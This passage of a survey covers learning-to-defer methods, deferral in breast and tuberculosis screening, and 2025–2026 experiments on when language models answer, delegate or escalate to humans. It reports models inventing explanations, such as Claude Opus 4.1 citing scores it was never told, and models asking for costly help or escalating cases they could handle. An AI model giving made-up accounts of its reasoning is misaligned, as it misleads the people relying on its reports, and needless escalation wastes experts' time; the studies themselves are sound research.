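If the expert does equally well on every case, the second loss is a constant and the method reduces to rejection learning. Otherwise the two methods can lead to opposite decisions. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide them itself.

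It is hard to train a network directly to make fewer mistakes, because a small change in its numbers usually leaves the count of mistakes unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, solved this by treating deferral as one more answer. A network that chooses among ten diagnoses gets an eleventh output, "defer". For each training case, the loss is

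$$-\ln p_{\text{correct}} - e\,\ln p_{\text{defer}}$$

where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis, and $e$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The network always gains by putting probability on the correct diagnosis, and it also gains by putting some on "defer" in the kinds of case that the expert gets right.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that the average loss is lowest when the network gives each diagnosis its true probability divided by $1 + h$ and gives "defer" $h/(1+h)$. The divisor is the same for both, so "defer" gets a higher output than the most likely diagnosis when $h$ is greater than $m$, which is the rule with a cost of zero. If the leading diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right and the physician has an 80% chance, the outputs are 0.33 and 0.44, and the network defers. The loss can also include a cost of consultation.

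A simpler method is to train one network to answer and another to predict when the expert will be right, then compare their confidence. With unlimited data and flexible enough networks, this leads to the same rule. In practice, some of the first network's training is wasted on cases that the expert will handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag tested both methods with a simulated expert who recognised five of ten kinds of picture perfectly and guessed on the rest. After training on 2,000 pictures, their method reached 70.1% accuracy and the simpler one reached 62.3%.

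Each training record must contain the case, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The expert's answers usually cost the most to collect, so Mozannar and Sontag also tried a version that needs fewer of them. They trained a network on human answers for 5,000 pictures to predict where people would be wrong, then used its predictions in place of human answers for 50,000 more. Their expert was a simulated average annotator, with answers drawn from those of about 50 people per picture. The annotator alone was right 95.2% of the time. The network and the annotator together were right 96.3% of the time with the learned rule and 95.1% with a rule that compared their separate confidences.

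The network kept 52% of the pictures and was right on 99.2% of them. This implies that the annotator was right on about 93% of the pictures the network passed along, so those pictures were harder than average for people too. Deferring them still helped, because the benefit depends on the difference in accuracy between the network and the annotator on each picture.

The records can also reflect information that only the expert has, such as what a physician found when she examined her patients. The rule can learn from the records that she is reliable on rashes without learning what she saw. But it can't distinguish between two patients with identical descriptions, even if an examination would settle one case and not the other.

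A more accurate pairing of program and expert is not necessarily fairer. Mozannar and Sontag trained a program to detect offensive tweets and measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the program alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 for the two together when the choice between their answers was made by comparing confidences.

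### Several experts, busy experts and tired ones

With several experts, the rule is to choose the party with the highest accuracy after subtracting its cost. The model is one of the parties and costs nothing to consult. A clinic might pay for a specialist on rare rashes and use a cheaper generalist for common ones. Training the rule normally requires every expert's answer to every training case, which quickly becomes expensive. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) cut the number of queries by asking at most one expert about each case. They pick that expert at random and are more likely to query them if the rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. The resulting rule was as accurate as one trained on all the answers, with fewer than 40% of the queries.

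The cost of a consultation also changes when cases have to wait. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that can send questions to a queue for human experts. The model's confidence is the agreement between its repeated answers. Each deferral takes up the expert's time and delays later questions, so the accuracy below which the model should defer depends on how many cases are already waiting. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, which sets $h$ to 1, so the model has to estimate only its own accuracy and the cost.

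The system has to learn its accuracy at each level of confidence while it is in use, and it receives the correct answer only when it defers a question. If its accuracy estimate is too low, it defers more and the experts' answers correct the estimate, but if the estimate is too high, it keeps its own answers and may never get the feedback needed to correct it. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the system use the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the results so far. It defers often at first and less often as evidence of its reliability accumulates.

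Other work on language models sets a fixed penalty for consulting a person. In Alkiek, Lee and colleagues' *HARISSA* (2026), a small model running on a laptop or local server uses probes on its own activations to decide whether to deliver an answer, think for longer or hand the question to a person. Each handover carries a fraction $\mu$ of the penalty for a wrong answer, however hard the question is for that person. By the deferral rule, $\mu$ should be $(1-h) + c$. If a person is right 80% of the time ($h = 0.8$) and consulting them adds a penalty of 0.05 ($c = 0.05$), $\mu$ should be 0.25, but this would be too low for questions that the person usually gets wrong.

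An expert's accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's method lets $h$ depend on the time as well as the case. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next, tracks when the expert has recently been right or wrong and adjusts the decision to defer.

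Mou and colleagues tested this on picture recognition with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Ordinary learning to defer gave accuracies of 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9%, and the new method gave 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. When they replayed 200 real answers from each annotator, the gains were about the same size, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the usual pattern over a session, and the feedback matters more when an expert departs from that pattern. The system gets this feedback only on cases it defers, so if it has stopped consulting a tired radiologist, it may not detect that she has recovered.

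In a test on chest X-rays, the researchers based a radiologist's decline over the working week on a study of fatigue, but exaggerated it to make the methods easier to compare. The size of the gain in this test is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital could expect. No real clinician has yet worked with the system.

### Deferral in breast screening

One of the largest medical tests of a learned deferral rule used mammograms. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that works with an existing diagnostic AI without altering it. CoDoC receives only the AI's score for an image and decides whether to accept the AI's diagnosis or send the image to clinicians. It learns the rule from past cases with the AI's score, the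 clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. For every possible score, it estimates whether the clinicians or the AI would do better, with an adjustable weight for missed cancers against false alarms. Because cancers are rare in screening, it smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores to keep a few unusual cases from having too much influence on the rule.

Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the rule for British screening on 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and used about 48,600 more to choose its settings. They then tested it on past mammograms from 25,856 other women, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle the result.

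| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The AI was worse than the readers on both measures, yet adding it improved the result, as in the 400-question example. With the setting for fewer false alarms, readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7, and recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The study's abstract reports a 25% cut in false positives, but the table implies about 20%.

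CoDoC learned from the readers as a group, but when it deferred to a single reader, it still improved at least one of the two measures for every reader in the test, including those whose opinions were not used in training. That is encouraging for a model that has only a profession's average record to go on, although these readers all did the same narrow task.

The researchers also applied CoDoC to five commercial AI systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and it improved three of them. For the two most accurate systems, even the best possible rule based on the AI's score, fitted to the test cases, gave almost no gain. Those systems were much better than the radiologists overall, and their scores gave little indication of where a radiologist would have done better. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

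All of these results come from applying the rule to decisions that clinicians had already made. Clinicians might examine a case differently if they knew the AI had deferred it to them because of low confidence.

In a later prospective trial, Elías-Cabot and colleagues let AI clear mammograms in the screening programme of Córdoba, Spain (OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*). According to the abstract on Cancer.fr, 31,301 women took part between March 2022 and January 2024. The researchers put each woman's mammogram through both ordinary double reading and a second procedure, in which mammograms that the AI rated low risk counted as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second procedure reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women (AuntMinnie's *Mammography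 AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*).

The trial is good evidence that radiologists don't need to read every mammogram. But its rule depended only on the AI's estimate of risk, as in rejection learning, and not on where radiologists do better than the AI. The AI support for the remaining cases may also explain some of the extra cancers found.

A rule fitted to old records can also go out of date because the model's scores change, even if the experts stay the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Google's mammography system ran on 9,266 live cases at 12 British sites without influencing care. The cases differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the system's thresholds.

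## Tests in which a model chooses between itself and a partner

In breast screening, software fitted to past records selects which cases go to a clinician. A language model in a conversation has to make this choice itself, using only the prompt and its assessment of its own answer. Several experiments since 2025 have tested how well models do this, nearly always with a simulated partner.

### Judging a teammate from its record

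*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts a test from animal research in which animals can skip a trial when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many questions right as possible for the team. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions. For each one, it shows the model's own answer and whether the teammate was right, but not whether the model was right. The model never has to state its confidence, so writing a plausible number can't improve its result.

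Ackerman tested 17 models on difficult science questions and obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Every model had first answered all the questions alone. Ackerman then measured the correlation between answering a question correctly alone and choosing to answer it in the game, after adjusting for clues that any reader could use, such as the question's topic and length. The highest correlation for any model on any set of questions was 0.3, where 1 would mean perfect self-knowledge.

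One reason is that the models' internal confidence was only a moderate guide to correctness, with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75. When Ackerman compared the models' choices with the uncertainty in their answer probabilities, instead of with whether their answers were right, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models also relied on misleading clues. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those.

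Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, so they did take the teammate's record into account. But some rarely delegated even when the teammate had got all 50 earlier questions right. OpenAI's models were significantly biased towards answering themselves in 15 of 16 tests. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, reports that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash instead delegated too much. Some of the models' explanations were plainly invented. Claude Opus 4.1 hadn't been told its own results, but it claimed to have got 11 of 50 questions right when explaining why it delegated one question, and 32 of 50 when explaining why it answered another.

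Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than its better member would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Most teams scored well below their better member.

A weak signal can still be useful if the two parties are about equally good. Suppose the model and the teammate are each right half the time, and the model passes on half the questions. If the correlation between answering and being right is 0.3, the model is right on 65% of the questions it keeps and would have been right on 35% of those it passes on. The team's accuracy is then

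$$0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 57.5\%$$

If the teammate is right 80% of the time, the same choices give 72.5%, which is worse than the 80% from passing every question to the teammate. A model with such a weak signal should therefore pass on every question when its teammate is much better. The models that wouldn't defer to a perfect teammate failed at this easier decision, which requires no knowledge of individual questions.

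The newest models in these tests date from August 2025. A record of 50 questions is also too short to measure a teammate's accuracy precisely, since the standard error is about 7 percentage points for a teammate who is right half the time. But this can't explain why a model would refuse to defer to a teammate with a perfect record.

### Stated accuracy and stated costs

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, stated the expert's accuracy in the prompt, so the models did not have to judge it from a record. They tested seven open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 2,291 four-option exam questions. A right answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earned nothing. A model that consulted the expert lost a fixed number of points, plus more for waiting. They tested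 each model on every question under all 54 combinations of three expert accuracies, three fixed deductions and six waiting deductions.

The model replied with a single digit, which either chose an answer or asked for the expert. In a separate run without an expert, the researchers measured and calibrated the model's confidence in its answer. They could then work out when the deferral rule would favour asking.

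When consultation was free, an increase in the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have raised the models' rate of asking for help by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6, and four of the seven models asked the more accurate expert less often.

The highest penalty for waiting was 1.5 points. With that penalty, a model that asked the expert scored −0.5 points at best, even if the expert was right, while a model that gave its own wrong answer scored 0. Asking was therefore a mistake however accurate the model or the expert was, yet the models asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of the questions. You et al. also tested a wider group of 46 models, including some from leading companies. At the highest penalty, 28 of them clearly asked on more than 5% of the questions and 16 on more than half.

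The models asked for help more often when they were less confident. With no waiting charge, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth. Of the quantities in the deferral rule, they made some use of their own chance of being right, $m$, but very little of the expert's chance, $h$, or the cost, $c$. Irrelevant wording sometimes had a larger effect than $h$ or $c$. Five of the seven models asked more often, by up to 23 percentage points, when told that the expert would reply after 0 seconds at no charge.

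To find out where the comparison went wrong, the researchers removed the exam questions and gave the models only numbers. The models could nearly always report the expert's accuracy and the cost, and say which of two numbers was larger. But when they had to use their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost to choose between answering and asking, they chose correctly only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Always choosing the same option would have scored 50%. When the prompt gave the expected score of each option, they chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

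This failure may be weak evidence about models that can write out a calculation. You et al. had switched off reasoning and required an immediate answer, so the models had to subtract the cost and compare the results without writing anything down. Putting the expected scores in the prompt isn't a good remedy, because in three models that answered science questions, a table of scores reduced the accuracy of their own answers by 6 to 36 points in the original set-up.

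Training helped more. Three methods, applied to three models, cut regret by 59% to 87%, from at least 0.100 points per question to at most 0.041. However, the trained models were less consistent. The researchers presented groups of three conditions in which consulting had the same expected score, so the models should have made the same choice in all three. Their choices differed within 5% to 10% of these groups before training and 11% to 31% afterwards. Part of this increase may come from the models responding to the terms at all, since a model that always asks for help is perfectly consistent. One model trained with a waiting charge that never varied was inconsistent in less than 1% of the groups, but it seldom switched between asking and answering when it should have.

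### How much self-knowledge adds

You and colleagues also tested having software outside the model make the choice. Eight small models answered 2,000 trivia questions, and the expert was a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64% of the time. The researchers kept both models' answers fixed and applied the deferral rule using the small model's calibrated confidence in each answer. This earned 0.180 to 0.273 points per question more than letting the small models choose, averaged over 18 combinations of cost and wording.

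They then replaced the confidence in each answer with the model's average accuracy, so that the rule made the same choice for every question under a given set of costs. The gain was just as large, at 0.185 to 0.276 points. Using the model's confidence in each answer added nothing, and for some models slightly lowered the score.

That result doesn't mean that self-knowledge is generally worthless. In 7 of the 18 combinations, the charges were so high that the same choice was best for every question, however confident the model was. Much of the gain probably came from avoiding such charges, which takes no self-knowledge. One of the eight models, Gemma-4-E4B, had the same confidence in all its answers, so its confidence gave no information about which answers were more likely to be right.

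Another reason may be that the rule set the expert's chance of being right at 64% on every question, when many questions that are hard for the smaller models are probably hard for the expert, Qwen3-32B, too. Suppose a model is right on 70% of 50 easy questions and 30% of 50 hard ones, and estimates both rates exactly. Suppose also that consultation is free and the expert is right on 64 of the 100 questions. Under the rule, the model answers the easy questions itself, because 70% is more than 64%, and hands the hard ones to the expert.

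| Expert's accuracy | Choosing by question | Always asking |
|---|---|---|
| 64% on easy and hard questions | 35 + 32 = 67 right | 64 right |
| 90% on easy, 38% on hard | 35 + 19 = 54 right | 64 right |

In the second row, the model's perfect self-knowledge leads the team to get ten fewer answers right. The model compares a precise estimate of its own chances with a crude average for the expert, so it keeps the questions on which the expert would have helped most. If it also had the expert's accuracy on the easy questions, which is 90%, it would hand every question to the expert.

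The model and a physician may differ much more in what they find hard than the model and Qwen3-32B do, since Li and colleagues found only a weak link between what models and medical students find hard. If the link is also weak for practising specialists, a model's confidence on each case should help it choose between itself and a physician more than it helped in the trivia test.

### How sure a model must be before it acts

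A model that knows its accuracy still has to decide how much accuracy is enough. Barkan and colleagues' job offers couldn't show whether a model with a high cut-off was averse to risk or had inflated estimates of its chances. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tried to separate these explanations by telling models how accurate a prediction was likely to be.

The researchers used five datasets of real human decisions and judgements. Four recorded whether hotel guests kept or cancelled their bookings, whether a lender approved or rejected applications, whether readers rated Wikipedia comments as toxic, and how viewers rated films. The fifth recorded whom people thought a self-driving car should save in an accident, and the researchers reported it separately because it isn't a typical task for an agent. The model predicted the recorded decision, then chose whether to act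 on its prediction or escalate the case to a human. The prompt usually included the accuracy of a simple rule for that kind of case. For example, it might say that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

The recorded decision is correct by definition, so the human in the deferral rule is always right. If acting on a wrong prediction is $R$ times as bad as escalating, the model should act when its chance of being right is above $1 - 1/R$, which is 75% when $R = 4$.

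DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each of eight models escalated half its cases. The last column of the table shows the cost ratio at which that accuracy would be the right threshold for escalating.

| | Escalates half its cases at an accuracy of | Cost ratio that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
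| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The figures above 100% come from fitting a straight line to the results, and imply that these two models would escalate most cases even if the prediction were certain to be right. None of the other thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts for this test gave no costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see far fewer cases reach its staff, even with the same instructions. Model size did not predict caution, since the larger model was more cautious in the Qwen family but less cautious in the GPT-5 family.

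When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the researchers inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it escalated. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied estimate of 80% against a real accuracy of 78%. But across types of case, its estimate ranged from 38 points too low for loans to 27 points too high for toxic comments. The method is indirect, because the figure in the prompt described a simple rule, and a model might reasonably have thought its own prediction better or worse than that.

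DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation. The table shows how often they made the better choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs given, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs given | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs given and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved little unless it was both given the costs and allowed to reason. After training on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the prompt and calculate the expected cost, it chose correctly almost every time, including on film ratings, which were left out of the training.

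The same trained model did much worse when the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, because it had learned to use an estimate of its accuracy but not to make one. It made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Its choices were still right about 84% of the time overall, but this average overstates how well it estimated its accuracy, because any estimate between 75% and 85% leads to the same choice at five of the six cost ratios tested. At the remaining ratio, where the threshold was 75%, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

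The assumption that the human is always right also matters outside the experiment. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time and a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the model should act when its chance of being right is above 55%. If the reviewer were always right, the threshold would be 75%. A model trained with the higher threshold would therefore send the reviewer cases it should have handled itself, those where its chance of being right was between 55% and 75%.

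### When the prompt gives every probability

For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as delegating a job, paying for a check or helping the partner improve. The scenarios cover 23 kinds of collaboration, from settling conflicting advice to dividing up a search. Because the prompt states all the probabilities and costs, the researchers could calculate the best choice at every point.

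In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs, the first and third of type X and the second of type Y. For each type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is reliable. A reliable partner succeeds 90% of the time and an unreliable one 30%. Instead of delegating, the model can pay for a backup that always succeeds. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's reliability on X, with reliable and unreliable equally likely.

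Suppose the partner succeeds at the first job. The probability that it was reliable rises to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = 0.875$$

Allowing for the software change lowers this to $0.6 \times 0.875 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.725$, so the partner's chance of success at the last job is $0.725 \times 0.9 + 0.275 \times 0.3 = 0.735$. Failure at that job costs 12, so delegating it has an expected cost of $12 \times 0.265 = 3.18$, slightly less than the 3.50 for the backup. If the partner had failed at the first job, delegating the last would cost 5.88 on average and the backup would be better. A good model has to ignore the result of the Y job, which is irrelevant to this choice.

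GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The table also shows two kinds of mistake that other models often made.

| | All three choices best | Bought a needless test (of 32) | Paid to learn about the partner (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
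| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

In the 32 scenarios of the middle column, testing the partner was never worth the price. Of the 108 needless tests the models bought, 61 would have had no expected benefit even if they were free. A hospital would make the same mistake if it paid to review a physician's record but would consult her whatever the review found.

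The last column covers 15 scenarios in which the best first choice cost slightly more up front but revealed how good a partner was, which saved more later. Claude Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving in 14 of them. But in seven related scenarios, where an explicit audit provided the same kind of information, it bought the audit every time. So whether it paid for information depended on whether the prompt presented the information as a check.

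In a scenario about contracts, the best choice was a basic contract after the partner had succeeded and a performance contract after it had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 were rightly more cautious after the failure, but after both outcomes they chose a more protective contract than they needed.

To check whether the errors came from updating the probabilities, Chu and Huang added the exact updated figures to the prompt in 24 scenarios. This helped most models only a little, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 24 perfect scenarios to 23. Qwen3.8 27B improved from 12 to 20, but mostly because more of its replies were in a valid format. The main difficulty was apparently working out which action the probabilities favoured.

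### From given probabilities to estimated ones

A model that succeeds when the probabilities are stated can plan, but it may not be able to estimate those probabilities itself. A model working with a physician would not be told, for example, that she is reliable with a probability of 70% and succeeds 90% of the time when she is. Chu and Huang's example also doesn't require the model to know its own ability, because the alternative to the partner is a backup that never fails.

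Errors in estimating the partner's chance of success can easily change the model's choice. Delegating the last job is better if that chance is above 70.8%, and the true chance is 73.5%. If the model had to estimate the chance from 25 similar jobs, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points, and the model would wrongly choose the backup about a third of the time. Each such mistake would add only 0.32 to the average cost, because the two options are nearly equal. Larger errors can add more. Delegating the last job to a partner who succeeds only half the time costs 6 on average, so a model that mistook this partner for the one in the example would add 2.50 to the average cost by delegating instead of using the backup.

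The four main studies asked models to estimate different things, which explains much of the contrast between their results.

| | Partner's accuracy | Model's own accuracy | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate Game | 50 graded answers | Model has to judge | Simulated |
| Expert at a price | Stated | Model has to judge | Imaginary |
| Acting or escalating | Assumed perfect | Stated, or model has to judge | Source of the recorded decisions |
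| Three-stage scenarios | Follows from stated probabilities | Not needed | Simulated |

Models do best when the prompt leaves them nothing to estimate. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, found that models followed explicit written rules with a balanced accuracy of 97.3% to 100%. The clearest evidence that estimation makes a difference comes from Qwen3.5-9B. The same trained model chose almost perfectly when the prompt stated its accuracy, but did little better than chance at the 75% threshold when it had to estimate its accuracy itself.

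But giving models the numbers isn't sufficient. In a study by You and colleagues, models were given the expert's accuracy and the cost but largely ignored both. Those models were mostly small and had to answer without reasoning, whereas Chu and Huang tested much stronger ones. Even with identical information, the models in the three-stage scenarios differed by 40 percentage points, so general planning ability matters too.

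It is less clear whether stronger models are also better at choosing based on their own estimates. In the Delegate Game, newer models generally made more use of their internal confidence, but the only model that beat the better party was an earlier one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. None of these experiments tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a choice that required estimating both its own accuracy and its partner's. Its near-perfect planning would help considerably in such a test but wouldn't correct a wrong estimate of either accuracy.

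### Real people as partners

Two further experiments used answers from real people, but a rule outside the model determined the choice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), paid online participants checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI system with a search engine checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with its most common verdict. The system was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the participants' majority verdict was right on 80.6%.

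The researchers used the participants' verdict instead of the system's on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or less. The participants were right on 71.3% of these sentences and the system on 60.5%, and overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing which ones worked best, so the gain is slightly overstated, but accuracy improved with a range of cut-offs.

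The figures imply that the system was right about 92% of the time on the other sentences, and the participants about 82%. On the sentences where the system had low confidence, its accuracy was about 32 points lower, while the participants' was only 11 points lower. Low confidence identified sentences that were hard for the system in particular, so question-level confidence was useful here, unlike in the trivia test.

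Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found almost no such gain on harder and more varied questions. The tasks included graduate-level science, questions about long texts and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants answered the questions. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between them by confidence reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone, which could easily be due to chance.

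On 122 of the questions about which the model was least confident, participants were right 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model. Low confidence mostly identified questions that were hard for everyone. Participants were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of all the questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given an accuracy of about 78%. In the deception tests, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

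The participants in both experiments were members of the public. Specialists would presumably do much better on graduate-level science, and their mistakes might overlap less with the model's. Even the public's mistakes differed somewhat from the model's in one set of conversations with a hidden agenda, where people were better at noticing social manipulation and the model was better at noticing technical threats. A rule that considered the kind of threat might therefore gain more than one that used only the model's confidence.

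## How disagreement and the label of expert sway a model

When a model adopts a dermatologist's diagnosis, it may be responding to evidence that she is reliable or only to the word "dermatologist" in the prompt. Both lead to the same choice as long as dermatologists are better than the model, but they can be told apart when this dermatologist has a poor record or when someone with a less prestigious title has a better record.

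### Stated trust and actual bets

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared models' stated trust with their choices. In mid-2024 they asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music. Every model gave human experts the higher average rating, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 (Llama 3 70B). People also tend to trust human experts more, a bias psychologists call algorithm aversion.

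The researchers then showed the same models ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm and the true outcomes for six of the tasks, such as diagnosing heart disease. The model had to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm to get the next case right. One was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and each was the better predictor in half the trials. A model that always backed the better predictor would therefore have bet on the human half the time. Instead, the models bet on the algorithm in 69.9% of trials about student performance. Even for heart disease, where their preference for the algorithm was weakest, they chose it in 52.8% of trials and the cardiologist in 34.6%.

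The next table gives the chance that a model backed the better predictor on a typical task, calculated from Bo and colleagues' regressions. It includes six newer models they tested in January 2026.

| | Human is better | Algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

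When both predictors were called algorithms, the 2024 models showed no consistent preference between them, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the bias. Some preference for algorithms could be reasonable, since statistical formulas beat experts at certain predictions. But if a model gives its prior belief about each party the weight of 20 graded cases, it would prefer an algorithm with five right predictions out of ten to an expert with nine only if it already believed algorithms were at least 20 percentage points more accurate, and the same models had rated experts as more trustworthy.

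By January 2026, models no longer stated a preference for human experts. Of the six newer models, from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families, five showed no significant average gap in trust between experts and algorithms, and GPT-5 trusted algorithms slightly more. All six rated the algorithm above the expert more often than expected by chance. Their bets were much better than the older models' bets, and the remaining lean towards the algorithm narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

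The older models favoured the human more often in their ratings than in their bets, and the newer ones did the opposite. The reversal is partly arithmetic, because a model that always backs the better predictor bets on the human exactly half the time, whatever its ratings.

### The pull of the expert label

The expert label has a strong effect when a model doesn't have the source's track record. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with the unanimous answer of a group of one, three, five or nine, described as friends, experts or other language models. The researchers invented these answers and made them correct half the time under every label.

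The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine endorsed it. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, so the last column gives the range of the four models' error rates without any advice.

| | Nine experts | Nine language models | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
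| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

Wrong answers from nine friends affected the tested models about as much as wrong answers from nine language models did. The tested models were therefore responding to the label "expert" and not simply to "human".

In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models seldom changed their original answer. When the person was an expert, they changed it on about 7% of the factual questions and 13% of the moral ones. When they did change, they sided with the expert in 91% of cases on reading comprehension, 95% on reasoning and 81% on moral judgement. When the person was a friend, the figures were 40%, 38% and 28%. Calling the person an expert instead of a friend multiplied the odds of a change in that person's favour by about 14.

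These results fit the ratings from 2024 better than the bets. In both the ratings and the yes-or-no questions, the models had no results to judge by, and they favoured the human expert. Bo and colleagues also found that models gave an algorithm lower ratings when the prompt called it an "LLM agent".

### Holding on and giving in

A model's reaction to disagreement also depends on whether it can see its own earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The models then received advice from a fictitious language model, along with its supposed accuracy. The prompt showed the model's first answer in half the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. The researchers had recorded the model's confidence in its first answer,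 so they could measure a change of mind even when the model couldn't see that answer.

Gemma 3 12B, the most closely studied model, changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it gave the model no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. The effect resembles the extra confidence models give to any answer placed in their own turn of a conversation.

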